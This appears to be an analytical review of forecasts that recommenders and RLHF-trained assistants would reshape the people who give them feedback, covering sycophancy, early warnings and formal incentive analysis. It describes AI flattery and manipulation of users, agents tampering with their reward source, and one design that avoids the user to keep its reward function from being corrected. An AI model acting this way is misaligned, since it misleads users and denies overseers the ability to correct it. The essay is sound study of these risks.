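# Early forecasts that systems trained on human feedback would change the people who give it

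## What was predicted, and how the prediction can be tested

Many systems that people use every day learn from how people respond to them. Video sites use records of what visitors watch to choose the next video. Companies that build AI assistants ask people which of two answers they prefer and adjust the assistant to match. Feedback here means human responses that developers use as a training signal, such as clicks, ratings, thumbs-ups and choices between two answers. Training makes the system better at obtaining these responses.

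Before 2022, a number of researchers warned that a system can gain more approval either by giving people more of what they already approve of or by changing them so that their approval is easier to win. Most of these warnings concerned recommender systems, software that chooses which items to show a user, usually to raise clicks, viewing time or return visits. A few were broader. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that the problem can arise wherever human feedback enters training, since one way to improve performance "could be to alter human preferences, making them easier to satisfy". The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar claim in 2019.

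Since then, AI assistants have become notorious for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The warning made several claims, and some could be true while others are false, so sycophancy alone may not show that the whole warning came true.

### How the systems learn

A recommender estimates how likely the user is to click, watch or comment on each item it could show, and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. Arvind Narayanan writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the estimate comes down to how similar users engaged with similar posts. The software then adds the user's actual reaction to the data it uses for its next estimates.

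Companies use this kind of engagement as a stand-in for advertising revenue and returning users, which they care about more but have no good way to trace to a single choice of post. Clicks, by contrast, are recorded immediately. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, which led misleading thumbnails to spread until the company switched to expected watch time. Newer systems combine many signals. The trade publication PPC Land reported that X released the code behind its For You feed on January 20, 2026. By its account, the software predicts 15 kinds of response to each candidate post, including likes, replies and time spent but also blocks, mutes and reports, and combines them into a weighted score.

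Assistants start as language models trained to continue text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well with human raters or with a reward model. A rater is anyone whose feedback trains a system, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. A reward model is a second model that learns from human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an output, and its predictions then replace their ratings as the training signal. Developers use reward models because human judgements cost money and a reward model reduces the number that training needs (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

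*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) formally describes the usual way to train a language model on human feedback. Raters choose between pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model gives each answer a number, r, and treats the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal rewards mean an even split, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of raters would prefer A. Training adjusts the rewards so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The language model then writes answers, and an algorithm shifts it towards those with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same process for ChatGPT, with several reward signals instead of one.

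Developers can repeat the procedure by collecting new judgements on the updated model's answers, using them to refine the reward model, and training the next version with it. If the way raters judge answers has changed in the meantime, that change enters the training signal.

### The forecast in four links

The full forecast is a chain.

1. Changing people would raise the reward.
2. Training finds behaviour that changes them, and reinforces it.
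3. People do change.
4. The changed people give more approval, which feeds later training.

Link 1 holds only if some people are easier to please than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest two reasons this might be true for recommenders. There may be more content for some tastes than for others, and a person with a strong taste for one kind of content may engage more than a person with mild tastes. Predictable users also raise the system's score if that score depends on how well it predicts clicks.

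An invented example shows how the incentive works. A recommender earns one point per click. One user clicks on items she likes with probability 0.4, so 30 such recommendations earn 12 points on average. She clicks on items she dislikes with probability 0.1. Now suppose that five disliked items in a row would change her, and that she would then click on each later item with probability 0.7. The first five recommendations would earn 0.5 points on average and the other 25 would earn 17.5, for a total of 18, which is 50% more than the recommender would earn by showing her only items she likes.

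Whether a system would ever start changing a user this way depends on its horizon, the number of steps ahead whose rewards count in training. A myopic learner counts only the immediate reward of each action. At every step it compares 0.1 expected clicks for an item she dislikes with 0.4 for one she likes, and shows her the one she likes, so it never reaches the point where her preferences have changed. A long-horizon learner also counts later rewards, and over 30 steps it gains by changing her. The horizon must be longer than ten steps, because showing five disliked items instead of five liked ones loses 1.5 expected clicks, and regaining those at 0.3 per recommendation takes five more recommendations.

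Short horizons protect against influence that is slow and lowers reward at first, but not against influence that raises reward immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now and leaves users disillusioned later. A myopic recommender would choose clickbait that a recommender with a longer horizon would avoid.

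It can also be hard to tell whether a system is a greedy learner or a long-horizon one. Suppose a recommender picks each video greedily, but the score it maximises is the watch time of the whole session, which already includes the user's later behaviour. Carroll and colleagues show that if the operator keeps retraining such a system on fresh data, and its estimates are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that a long-horizon learner would have found. They add that real recommenders are messier than this, and that nobody has studied how much this weakens the effect.

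RLHF is hard to place in this scheme. Raters usually judge a single answer, with no later rewards, so on one reading the training is myopic. The same paper points out that sycophancy can still arise, because the model can pick up hints about what the user thinks and fit its one answer to them, without trying to make the user easier to please later.

### Pleasing people and reshaping them

Here, pleasing means giving people what they already approve of, without changing them. Reshaping means changing their beliefs, preferences or habits in a lasting way that makes their later approval easier to win. Both raise the reward, so the reward alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

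Suppose the recommender starts with no information about the invented user and shows her equal numbers of items she likes and dislikes. It gets 7.5 clicks from 30 recommendations. Once it has learned her taste, it gets 12 without having changed her. If it then changes her, it gets 18. An engineer who watched only the click count would see two improvements of similar size and could not tell that the second came from changing her.

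Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, put the distinction into one line of algebra. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a new one, and let D(φ) and D(θ) be the data that people generate under each. The error of the new model once it is running is then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + (Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))).

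The first term measures how well the new model fits people as they are, and reducing it is called learning. The term in brackets is the difference the model makes by altering people, and reducing it is called steering. *Performative Power* (2022) makes the same distinction for firms. A firm with enough influence over a population can push people towards more predictable behaviour instead of getting better at predicting them. The equation is true by definition. Steering includes changes that vanish as soon as the model does, while reshaping covers only the changes that last.

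Sycophancy, at least at first, is a matter of pleasing people rather than changing them. Shapira and colleagues show why it can arise without anyone changing. Their formula, which describes an idealised version of RLHF, can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a user states something false, and 73% of raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the user, which corresponds to a one-point lead in reward. If the starting model agrees half the time, training at unit strength raises its rate of agreement to 73%. Training at twice that strength raises it to 88%, which is more agreement than the raters asked for. The increase comes from a bias the raters had from the start.

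Sycophancy confirms a premise of the forecast, that training on approval can find ways to win approval that the designers did not intend. This is close to link 2 but does not establish it, because link 2 concerns behaviour that changes people. A sycophantic answer provides no evidence about links 3 and 4. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that recent work treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, without assuming any strategy behind it, and that most studies do not directly measure its effect on users' beliefs. Of the 106 experts surveyed for the paper, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

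The two categories can still overlap. A person whose assistant agrees with him for months may grow surer of his opinions, or start marking down answers that contradict him. That would be reshaping, but possibly only as a by-product, if training favoured agreement because it pleased him at the time and not because it later changed him. In that case link 3 would hold, and perhaps link 4, but link 2 would fail. An answer that wins a rater over with an authoritative tone or by leaving out awkward facts is harder to classify. It influences his judgement, but it is reshaping only if the effect outlasts the rating.

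### What would count for and against each link

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when a behaviour would raise performance, whether or not any system behaves that way. The term is useful for the first half of the chain, because Link 1 is a claim that such an incentive is present. To test it, researchers can compare the reward a system gets from people as they are with the reward it gets from people who have changed, minus any reward it loses in changing them. The link fails if the changed users click no more than before, if they leave the service, or if the gain comes after the period over which the system is optimised.

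An incentive can exist without affecting a given learner. In the same vocabulary, a learning method *reveals* the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and the learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually picks up the behaviour. Good evidence for link 2 would be behaviour that changes people, becomes more common as training goes on, and stops spreading when experimenters cut off the later rewards. If it spreads just as fast without those rewards, some other benefit is causing the spread. Finding no such behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learner may have been too small, the training too short, or the experimenter unlucky.

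Another problem with language models is that behaviour seen after RLHF may have been there before. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work found sycophancy in models that had only learned to continue text, but that a later attempt to find it in OpenAI's base models failed. Attributing a behaviour to training on feedback therefore requires comparing the same model before and after that stage.

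Testing link 3 requires a baseline, because people change anyway. A user who watches more political videos in October than in June may have been following an election. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed using "natural" preference shifts as the baseline. These are the changes in a user's tastes that would occur with a recommender that picked items at random, which approximates having no recommender. The experimental equivalent is to randomly assign people to use a system or not, and to measure them again some time afterwards. If both groups change in the same way, or the difference fades within days, that would count against link 3.

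It also matters that researchers follow the same individuals. Suppose half of a site's users click with probability 0.4 and half with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.3. If the second half stops using the site, the average rises to 0.4 although nobody's taste has changed. Krueger and colleagues correctly count this as a change in the system's data that the system itself caused, but it does not show that the system changed anyone.

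The cleanest test of link 4 is to show people the same answers or videos before and after they use the system for a long period, and see whether their approval rises. If people approve more only because the system has improved, their approval of the same material should not change. It might also fall, as with clickbait.

The second half of link 4 depends on whose responses are used for training. With a recommender, the person who changes is normally the person who clicks, so the changed responses go directly back into training. With an assistant, the two may be different people. If paid annotators supply all the ratings, even a change in millions of users doesn't affect the reward model, and the feedback loop stays open. The loop closes when a company trains on its own users' reactions, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for an April 2025 update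 to GPT-4o.

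## Written warnings before 2022

Most people who warned before 2022 that AI systems would change their users did so in a few sentences, without a model or experiment. Such an argument can make link 1 plausible by showing that a system would gain from changing people if certain assumptions hold. It is much weaker evidence on the other links, because reasoning alone can't establish how easily people change or whether a given training method would lead a system to change them.

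### Machines that make people happy

The worry predates Facebook. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to make superintelligent machines safe. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that recognition into more powerful machines as their source of reward, so a smile would serve as feedback, as a thumbs-up does today.

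Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, objected on a mailing list in May 2003. Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered the objection the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky had written that "euphoride", evidently a drug that makes people happy, would satisfy such a reward, as would vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The drug would change people so that they smile more easily, whereas the mannequins would replace them.

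Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would build a model of the world that associates happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This explains how a machine could know that people do not want to be drugged, but not why a machine whose reward counts only the signs of happiness would care.

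Yudkowsky's later version of the objection left out the drug. In a draft book chapter, he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy could tell a smiley face from a human one. The smiley-face version became better known, but in it the machine fools its own detector rather than changing people.

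Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general AI, described an idealised agent that always chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward in his article *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, dated January 2003. Near the end, he remarked that sufficiently intelligent agents could raise their rewards by psychologically manipulating their human "teachers", or by threatening them. He thought that anything more intelligent than humans would be able to do this, but did not predict when it would happen. His remark only partly matches the forecast, because threatening teachers into giving rewards does not change what they like.

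By 2012, nine years after his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hibbard had changed his proposed machine's goal from smiles to "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that a machine with this goal would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, which is reshaping in the full sense. He credited Hutter and another researcher, Daniel Dewey, with describing the general problem.

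Hibbard also proposed a solution in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, published the same year. The machine would maximise u_now(L), the score that a person would give today to a future life L, instead of u_later(L), the score that she will give that life once she is living it. For example, she might today give 0.9 to a life full of friends and 0.3 to a life in front of a television, while the machine could alter her until she gave the television 1.0. A machine that maximises u_later will alter her, because 1.0 is higher than 0.9. Altering her does not raise u_now, because the television life is still scored at the 0.3 she gives it today. Hibbard also fixed the list of people whose scores count, so that the machine could not do better by creating new people who are easier to please.

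The repair needs a model of each person detailed enough to predict what she would think of a future she has not seen, and a recommender has nothing like that. Each click reflects any effect the recommender has already had on the user, so training on clicks is always training on u_later.

### A feed that keeps its users awake

By 2017 the system in question was one that people used every day. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, warned about what they called the curator algorithm, the software with which a social network decides what to show a user at each moment. They wrote down its task as a reinforcement learning problem with four parts:

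- a state, which includes what is on the user's screen and an estimate of the user's state of mind
- a set of actions, each of which shows the user some content
- a reward, such as revenue or the time that the user spends on the site each day
- a policy, the strategy for choosing actions, which training adjusts to raise the reward over the long run.

Their argument depends mostly on the first item. Once the state includes the user's state of mind, changing it is an available move, like capturing a piece in a board game.

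They illustrated three kinds of manipulation with a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. In a first-order manipulation, the owner asks customers to buy more. A second-order manipulation is indirect but has an obvious purpose, such as a poster of people enjoying their drinks. A third-order manipulation is indirect and hidden, such as giving away heavily salted snacks.

An algorithm that sells energy drinks could show an advertisement to a tired student late at night before an exam, which is the equivalent of the poster. It could also exhaust her with the content it chooses and, over a longer period, disrupt her sleep, which is the equivalent of the salted snacks. An algorithm that sells dating site memberships could encourage groups of friends to talk in ways that leave one of them out, so that he becomes lonely and responds better to the advertisements. The disrupted sleep is a clear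 example of reshaping because it is a lasting change of habit that makes later sales easier, though the student responds with a purchase rather than approval.

Hutter and Yudkowsky had superhuman machines in mind, but in 2017 Albanie and colleagues called manipulation by social networks "feasible with currently available technology". They cited the detailed data that networks held on each user, the power of new learning methods, and how quickly a network could measure users' responses.

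The writers relied mostly on analogies. A system trained to play an Atari boxing game had learned to win by trapping its opponent in a corner, and they expected similar tricks to work on people. Casinos, for example, already used surprise rewards to keep gamblers at the tables. The closest example to a real case was the websites that made money from false political stories during the 2016 US election. The companies behind them found by trial and error that such stories drew the most clicks, so they produced more. This shows that chasing clicks can lead to harmful content, but the companies didn't need to change their readers to get those clicks.

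The paper's algorithm also differs from the ones then in use. As evidence that reinforcement learning is suited to choosing content, the authors cited work on a contextual bandit, a method that learns which item a given kind of user is likely to click on. A standard bandit ignores how each recommendation affects what the user does later, so it could not find a strategy that reduces clicks tonight but increases them after a month of bad sleep. The paper gives good reason to think that an algorithm that selects content to maximize long-term results would have an incentive to manipulate people, but it gives no evidence that any network was running one.

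As a short-term measure, Albanie and colleagues recommended a partial firewall between the algorithm and the data on how users respond. The reasoning is sound, because a learner that never sees the later responses cannot find out which changes in people increase its reward. They acknowledged that too strict a firewall would also stop social networks from improving their service.

### Persuasion by trial and error

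In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai extended the worry to AI systems that sincerely try to help. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, particularly inputs designed to fool them, and Dai suspected that human values have the same weakness. An AI searching for what people most want could come across options they cannot resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. These would change people's values for the worse even though nobody had rewarded the AI for changing them, so link 3 would occur without links 1 and 2.

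Dai also discussed deliberate manipulation, and pointed out that it is easier to train a system on feedback to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. Checking whether a person has accepted an opinion is easy, so a system can learn to instil opinions by trial and error, but no simple measurement separates manipulation from useful information. Another researcher replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason slowly and notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Dai thought this defence might often work against other people, but doubted that it would work against a much stronger optimiser.

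In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano built a broader forecast around the same asymmetry and thanked Dai for one of the examples. Christiano had helped to develop training on human preferences two years earlier. He wrote that he could convince Bob to vote for Alice by trying many ways of persuading him and keeping the ones that work. He could not use the same method to help Bob figure out whether to vote for Alice, because no quick measurement would tell him whether he had succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to measure someone's reported life satisfaction than whether they have a good life, and easier to find out whether they feel less uncertain than whether they know more.

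Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal throughout the economy and government. He thought manipulation would keep improving by trial and error until human reasoning could no longer compete with it. He expected a gradual decline, with no moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong. He did not name a year.

Christiano's forecast covers systems that please people as well as systems that change them. A system can raise a person's reported satisfaction by improving their life, persuading them to think better of it, or lowering their hopes. Christiano did not need to separate these, because his complaint was that the measurement rewards all three. But the distinction is essential for judging the forecast that people would change, because his essay would fit a world full of flattering software about as well as one in which software had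 changed its users.

### Russell's argument about clicks

The best-known version of the warning appeared later in 2019 in *Human Compatible*, a book by Stuart Russell, lead author of a widely used AI textbook. Zach Freitas-Groff quotes the central passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). Russell's argument has five premises, but he leaves the fourth largely unstated.

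1. Companies typically design recommenders to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items she sees.
2. A recommender gets more clicks from a user who is more predictable.
3. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.
4. The choice of items can change what a user wants.
5. The algorithm learns to change its environment in whatever way raises its reward, and the user's mind is part of that environment.

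It follows that the algorithm will make its users more extreme.

The second premise is true only if "predictable" means that a user's clicks fall on a kind of item that the site can identify and supply. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but has no value to the site. In an invented example, half of a site's items lean left and half lean right. A moderate user clicks on 30% of the items from either side, while a partisan clicks on 60% of the items from her own side and none of the others. If the site picks items at random, each user clicks on 30% of them. Once the site knows their tastes, it can raise the partisan's rate to 60% by showing her only items from her own side, but the moderate's rate stays at 30%.

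On this reading, the argument predicts a drift towards strong tastes of every kind, not just political ones, because a passion for chess would serve the site as well as a passion for one party. Some early observations of YouTube fit this. In January 2020, Quanta Magazine reported that a researcher had found that videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. But she was describing what YouTube offered her, which is not evidence that anyone who watched the videos gave up meat, ran further or became easier to please.

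Russell's third premise is an empirical claim, and the passage that Freitas-Groff quotes contains no data for it. The conclusion depends most on the fifth premise. Russell writes that the algorithm behaves "like any rational entity", which assumes that it considers the later effects of its choices. A myopic recommender does so only if its designers have built later behaviour into the score.

Russell made the boldest claims of these writers about timing and consequences. He wrote as if the process had already taken effect, and counted among its results the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract underlying democracies, and possibly the end of the European Union and NATO. He acknowledged that some humans had helped. Even if all five premises are true, they do not support claims of that size, because they establish only the direction in which a recommender would push people,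 not how far. Fascism also had other causes long before recommenders existed.

The first principle of Russell's own proposal for safe AI is that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. A machine could obey this principle literally by giving people preferences that are easier to realise, which is the error Hibbard had found in his own design. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, notes that Russell warns in his book against the temptation to engineer human preferences with AI. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell's answer was that robots could learn people's "meta-preferences", their preferences about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. Hibbard added that it is an open question how people today would value a future in which their values are different.

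### The objection that changing people is too hard

Freitas-Groff posted his objection in April 2021. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but doubted that the systems of the day were doing so. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be too small to distinguish from noise, and small compared with the gain from finding items that people already like.

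He also distinguished changing what people want from giving them new information. A recommender may show someone a YouTube channel she had never heard of, after which she predictably watches more of its videos. The recommender has an incentive to do this, and her behaviour changes, but she may have wanted that sort of video all along and only now know where to find it. For Russell's claim to hold, the algorithm must change what people want while the information they have stays the same.

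The invented user from the discussion of horizons shows why the point about small gains is strong. The recommender lost 1.5 expected clicks by changing her, but soon recovered them because her click rate rose from 0.4 to 0.7. If the rate had risen only to 0.41, the recommender would have needed 150 further recommendations to break even, so a learner that maximizes clicks over the next 50 or 100 steps would not change her.

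Noise in the click rates is less of an obstacle than delay. To tell a click rate of 0.41 from one of 0.40, with a difference of twice the standard error, an analyst needs about 19,000 recommendations to changed users and as many to unchanged ones, which a large platform makes in moments. It is harder for the algorithm to connect a click in June with something it showed the same user in March, because she has since seen thousands of other items and had experiences outside the platform. More users help with this only if the learning method looks for such connections.

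One reader replied that Facebook had at least experimented with such a method. A 2018 paper described how the company adjusted its notifications using a deep Q-network, a deep reinforcement learning method that estimates the total reward that will follow an action, including later reward. The reader reasoned that Facebook was unlikely to have chosen this method over a bandit unless it wanted the system to plan ahead, at least over a short period. If the system's data about each user reflected that user's preferences, the system would in theory have an incentive to change those preferences. The reader added that the paper did not analyse the experiments in enough detail to tell whether a myopic bandit could have been enough, but was considerably more concerned after reading it.

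The reply weakens one defence of existing platforms, that none of them used a method capable of looking ahead, but it does not answer the main objection. Freitas-Groff had asked for evidence that people's preferences were changing, and a system that controls notifications could raise its reward just by learning when people like to receive them.

### From feeds to assistants

None of the texts about recommenders mentions a system that converses with its users. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues extended the concern from feeds to training on human feedback in general, in a single sentence. They had been discussing news recommendation, where a system can improve its accuracy by changing its readers instead of its predictions, which they called a form of cheating. They wrote that one promising way to tell a system which methods are acceptable is to learn its reward from human feedback, but that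 the same issue can arise "whenever human feedback is used in training", since a system could then gain by making people easier to satisfy.

The sentence applies to ChatGPT, which did not yet exist, as much as to a news feed. Its three authors knew the method well. One of them, Jan Leike, was the lead author of one of the two papers they cited on learning rewards from human feedback.

The forecast is modest. The paper uses "can" and "could", gives no date, and does not describe how an assistant would alter anyone's preferences. Its experiments used artificial prediction problems and a simulated recommender, with no human raters. It is more specific about news feeds, which it says may drive moderate readers away with inflammatory content or may change a reader's own interests. To support the second possibility, it cites research on the illusory truth effect, in which people who have seen a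 false news story once find it more credible the next time. That research is evidence that mere exposure can alter a belief, but the paper only presumes that these people will then want more such stories.

Krueger and colleagues distinguished a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often preferred the first kind, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and a system should not prevent that.

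Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) brought the word "sycophant" into the discussion. It compares training very capable models to hiring, where the employer is like a child who has to judge adults. Some candidates are "saints", who share the employer's goals. Others are "schemers", who perform well only until they have a chance to pursue their own goals. "Sycophants" want the employer's approval and will seek it in ways that harm the employer in the long run. All three may behave identically during training, so developers can't tell from good ratings which one they have hired.

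Cotra's sycophant succeeds because its judges already cannot tell good work from work that only looks good. It might well lower their standards if it could, but her argument does not depend on that. Her idea is closer to the behaviour that later made assistants notorious, but the sentence by Krueger and colleagues better matches the forecast that systems would change the people who give them feedback.

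Late in 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes brought the two ideas together in an analysis of persuasion by AI. Unlike Russell, she thought the effects of social media persuasion were probably overblown, and that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers. But friends and partners strongly influence people's views, and she expected people to spend much more time with AI assistants and companions. She argued that even if no company set out to build a persuasive system, training on simple customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and lock in their existing misconceptions.

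In the scenario Barnes labelled central, companies would be improving their assistants largely through user feedback within five years. On contentious topics, assistants would get the best feedback by giving compelling arguments for the user's position and weak versions of the other side's, so they would learn to do this more and more. Within ten years, it would be fairly obvious that assistants told people what they wanted to hear when the truth was hard to check, and nobody would be making a real effort to fix it.

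Barnes predicted that assistants would be sycophantic by the end of 2026 and described a mechanism. This is also a forecast that people will change, since a person whose misconceptions are locked in is harder to correct. But that change is a by-product, and Barnes did not claim that an assistant would agree with users in order to make them easier to please later, as link 2 requires.

### Choosing warnings with hindsight

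Anyone who collects these texts in 2026 knows that sycophancy became a problem, and will tend to look for passages that anticipated it rather than for predictions about AI that did not come true. There is no complete list of predictions from 2003 or 2019, so nobody can say what share of the warnings came true.

Quoting selectively from a single text can also exaggerate how much a writer foresaw. Yudkowsky mentioned the happiness drug in a few words before moving on to the mannequins. Barnes wrote three scenarios. In the pessimistic one, 30% of young single people would regularly be talking to an AI companion within five years, and in the optimistic one, governments would by then have banned romantic chatbots for users under 18. Quoting only her passage on flattering assistants would make her look more prescient than she claimed to be, although the passage does come from the scenario she called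 central, which counts in her favour.

There is also less evidence than the number of warnings suggests, because some writers drew on others. Hibbard's concession in 2012 drew on Hutter and Dewey. Christiano took an example from Dai and wrote that none of the concerns in his post were novel. Repeating an argument shows that people found it convincing, but does not make its premises more likely to be true.

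The warnings also differ in how easily they could be refuted. Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents "may" manipulate their teachers, and no observation of an ordinary chatbot or news feed could refute that. Albanie and colleagues made a claim about what was feasible in 2017, which is easier to refute, although a platform that manipulated nobody might still have been able to. Russell's claim is the easiest to refute because he described something that recommenders had already done to their users by 2019, and a study of those users could find that it had not happened.

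## Formal analysis of the incentive to influence people

Mathematics can settle part of link 1, the claim that changing people would raise a system's reward. Once researchers have described what a system can affect and what earns it reward, they can prove whether the claim follows from that description, whatever learning algorithm the system uses, but not that the description fits real people.

### Drawing the incentive

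Most of the formal work uses causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of decision problems. Square decision nodes represent the system's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent the quantities it is built to maximise, and round chance nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow from A to B means that A may affect B or, if B is a decision node, that the system knows A when it chooses.

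Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, applied the method to a recommender. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the user's clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because she clicks on some posts more than others. Another runs from the posts to a chance node for her opinions after reading them, and from there to her clicks. The recommender can therefore gain clicks by choosing posts that suit her current opinions or by changing her opinions so that she clicks more.

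An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), had asked which variables a system would benefit from setting at will. This covers too much. A recommender would gain if it could choose the opinions that a user held before she opened the site, but no post can alter those. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised the test for including things that a system cannot bring about. *Agent Incentives* therefore uses a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive. In symbols, a system has such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

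E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

U is the total utility, d is a decision the system could have made, and X_d is the value X would have taken under d. The left side is the expected utility if X takes the value X_d while everything else goes on as it does under the optimal policy.

The invented user from the discussion of horizons provides an example. Her click rate is 0.4 for liked items, 0.1 for disliked ones and 0.7 after five disliked items in a row. If only eight recommendations count, the best policy is to show her items she likes, which yields 3.2 expected clicks. If she saw the same eight items but had, after the fifth, the tastes that five disliked items would have produced, the last three would yield 0.7 each and the total would rise to 4.1. Because changing her tastes alone changes the total, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on them.

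The best policy still leaves her tastes alone, because changing them would earn only 2.6 clicks. An instrumental control incentive is therefore weaker than link 1. It means that her tastes affect the reward and that the recommender can affect her tastes, but not that changing them would earn more clicks than leaving them alone. If only five recommendations count, no click depends on her changed tastes, so even this weaker incentive disappears.

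Everitt, Carey and their co-authors proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. "Admits" means that some set of numbers compatible with the diagram would produce the incentive. The actual numbers may not produce it, because the effect an arrow allows may be zero. If there is no such path, however, the incentive is ruled out. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws a diagram must already know what can affect what.

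The method also suggests a fix, which is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts instead of for real clicks. If that model describes the user's original opinions, changing her opinions no longer increases the reward, and the path disappears. But the model must predict what she would have clicked on before the recommender influenced her, and ordinary click records include the effects of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it on its own.

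### Tampering with the source of reward

Marcus Hutter remarked in 2003 that intelligent agents might manipulate their human teachers, and he later helped to analyse the problem formally. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a revision of a paper first released in 2019, considers systems that can interfere with whatever produces their reward. When a reward function learns from human feedback, a system may influence how people train or update that function, which the paper calls feedback tampering.

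They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. They warn that a diagram cannot prove that such a goal exists, only rule it out. One example they give is a reward function that already gives every situation the maximum score. Tampering could not increase the reward, but the diagram would still contain a path from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward.

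Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares contain switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An agent that maximises its observed reward uses the switches to set both rewards to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area.

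The paper analyses several ways to remove the goal of tampering:

- The agent judges every possible future by its present reward function, and takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions. It then protects the function it has, so it avoids the user and collects rocks.
- The agent judges the future by its present reward function but plans as if that function would never change. It neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds.
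- The agent treats what the user does as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function. It visits the user as soon as possible to learn what that function is.
- The agent maximises the reward function that the user would have produced if the agent had followed a safe, fixed policy. It predicts that this function would reward diamonds, and collects them.

The first of these designs shows that removing the incentive to corrupt a goal can create an incentive to stop people from correcting it. All four depend on assumptions about the arrows, such as the assumption that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world. This is plausible for a number stored in a computer, but much less so for the preferences of a person who also acts on them.

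### Choosing which person to ask

A system can also bias what it learns from people without changing them. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied agents that learn their reward function while acting to maximise it.

Let a history h be everything that the agent has done and observed by the end. A learning process ρ gives each candidate reward function R a probability that depends on the history, P(R | h, ρ). The average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities, is

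e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R.

The agent chooses a policy π and has prior beliefs ξ about which environment μ it is in. The learning process is *unriggable* if the expected result,

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) e(h),

is the same for every policy, and if this remains true from any point partway through. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push the expected result towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

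A stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. This requires a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of the environment alone, so that for every R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

In words, the right reward function is already a fact about the world, and the agent's actions can only help it learn that fact.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts that parent's answer. Banking is easier, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The result depends on what the child believes about the parents.

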